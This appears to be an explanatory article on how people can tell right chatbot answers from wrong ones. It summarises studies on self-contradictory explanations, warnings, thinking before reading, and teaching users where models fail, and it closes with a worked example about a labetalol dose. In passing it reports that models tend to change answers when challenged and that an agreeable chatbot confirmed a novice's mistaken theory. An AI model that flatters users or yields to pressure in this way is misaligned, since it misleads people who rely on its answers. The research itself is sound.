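Readers can sometimes spot an error from the answer alone. Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, while none of its explanations for right answers did. In one, Theta wrote that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. Readers could see from these figures that the share is only about half, even if they knew nothing about South America.

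People accepted 70% of the wrong answers when the explanations were contradictory and 83% when they were consistent. So contradictions helped people reject wrong answers, but people usually missed them or accepted the answer anyway. Because none of the right answers came with a contradiction, the experiment can't show how often people would reject a right answer over a harmless slip in its explanation.

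Some contradictions are visible only to people who know the subject. Suppose a chatbot writes that one medicine blocks a liver enzyme, and later that the same medicine can't affect a second one, which that enzyme breaks down. A pharmacist would see the conflict, but a patient may not know that blocking the enzyme can leave more of the second medicine in her blood. Kim and colleagues suggest that chatbots could highlight inconsistencies. This would help in such cases if the program that looks for inconsistencies understands the subject better than the reader does.

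Users can also ask the same question again in a new conversation, without hinting at an answer, and see whether the answers contradict each other. Models tend to change their answers when challenged, so a different reply after "Are you sure?" may not be evidence that the first one was wrong.

### Warnings and prompts to think first

A notice that chatbots make mistakes applies equally to right and wrong answers, as does a hedge on every answer, so neither helps users tell them apart. Most users also already know from experience that chatbots make mistakes. In a survey of 1,000 American users by Warren and colleagues, about 80% said they had received an inaccurate answer from a chatbot in the previous month, and only 39 people said they never verified answers.

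Participants in their experiment rated medical answers as less accurate than answers about gardening or physics, but they were no better at telling right medical answers from wrong ones. A warning that made users more suspicious in the same way would lead them to reject right answers along with wrong ones. It could still help people who can check, like the lawyers who cited the six invented cases.

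Another approach is to make people think about a question before they see the AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported in 2021 that this can reduce overreliance, though they studied earlier AI tools. The method seems best suited to people who can produce their own reasonable answer. Kim and colleagues chose not to ask for a first answer in their medical experiment because they didn't expect participants to know one.

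Thinking first can even backfire for a novice if the chatbot then confirms a mistaken theory, as an agreeable chatbot did in Bo and colleagues' experiment. A novice might do better to think about where to find a reliable answer, and look there before reading the chatbot's. Most people are unlikely to make that much effort for an ordinary question.

### Teaching people where models fail

If models fail more often on certain kinds of question, people could learn not to use them for those. In 2023, Mozannar and colleagues developed a way to find such patterns automatically, describe them in plain language and teach them to users. But when people answered exam questions with help from GPT-3.5, the lessons did not improve their accuracy. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues investigated why in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025).

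They first asked whether there were any patterns worth teaching. A good pattern should have high *coverage*, meaning that it accounts for many of the model's errors, and a high *error ratio*, the number of wrong answers divided by the number of right ones. They set the minimum error ratio at 0.5, which means the model is wrong on at least a third of the questions that fit the pattern.

Useful patterns did exist. On school mathematics problems covering 49 skills, GPT-3.5 had five skills above this limit, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors. The stronger GPT-4o had only one, which accounted for 11.2%. A user who knew GPT-4o's weakness perfectly would still have no warning of almost nine in ten of its errors. At an error ratio of 0.5, they would also give up two right answers for every wrong one they avoided. And because the two models had different weaknesses, what users learn about one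 model may not apply to the next.

The next problem was describing the patterns accurately. Stringham's team compared automatic descriptions with the known patterns on a scale from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match). Descriptions from the 2023 study's method never averaged more than 3.25, and those that score 3 often leave out something important. Showing GPT-4o the list of errors and asking what they had in common usually worked better, with scores of up to about 4.5.

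The 2023 study may also have measured the wrong thing. A person can recognise that a model is unreliable on a question and still get it wrong, because they don't know the answer either. Stringham and colleagues therefore tested whether people could predict the model's failures. They taught the descriptions from the 2023 study to 20 people, mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends. Eighteen predicted failures better afterwards. But everyone saw the same questions before and after the lesson, and there was no untaught group for comparison, so seeing the questions twice may explain some of the improvement.

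The effect also varied greatly by subject. On questions about global facts, the share of correct predictions rose from 13% to 87%. On machine learning it fell from 50% to 8%, and on moral scenarios from 64% to 12%. Participants seem to have applied descriptions to the wrong questions. This is a particular problem for novices, because recognising what kind of question one is asking takes some knowledge of the subject. Even those who correctly decide not to use the model need another way to get an answer.

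### A question about a dose

The medical question in Warren and colleagues' experiment was about the recommended oral dose of labetalol for high blood pressure. The right answer gave a starting dose of 100 mg twice a day, usually rising to 200–400 mg twice a day. The wrong answer started at 500 mg twice a day and rose to 1,000–2,000 mg. Both answers ended by advising the reader to consult a healthcare professional, so this advice could not help anyone tell them apart.

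Suppose a chatbot gives a patient doses that are all too high in much the same way, so the answer doesn't contradict itself. A hedge would help if the chatbot hedges mainly when it is wrong, but she can't tell whether it does from a single reply. If the chatbot had declined to answer, she would have been safe from the error without knowing any pharmacology. Asking again in a new conversation might produce a different dose, which would be a good reason not to rely on the answer. If it produced the same dose, the chatbot could still be repeating its mistake.

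Thinking first is unlikely to help her estimate the dose, but she might remember to look at the box. If her tablets contain 100 mg each, the chatbot's starting dose means taking five at once. If a doctor has already prescribed the drug, the label gives her dose, and she can see that the chatbot's is different. Neither check requires medical knowledge. Teaching her that chatbots are unreliable about rarely discussed drugs would be less useful, because she probably doesn't know how often people write about labetalol.

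A link to an official drug leaflet would be her best check on the chatbot. Doses are easier to look up than explanations, and she can compare 500 mg with 100 mg without understanding how the drug works. She has to make sure the page is about the same drug, taken by mouth, for the same condition. If it is, she can find the usual dose there, but not whether that dose is right for someone who has asthma or takes other medicines. Judging that takes medical knowledge, even if the chatbot has copied the leaflet perfectly.

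She should therefore ask a pharmacist or doctor before she starts the drug or changes her dose, and certainly if the chatbot, the leaflet and the label disagree. If she only wants to know what a word on the label means, a chatbot is probably good enough. People asking about snake plants can also take more risks. The wrong answer in the same experiment recommended watering every day, which would at worst have killed the plant.
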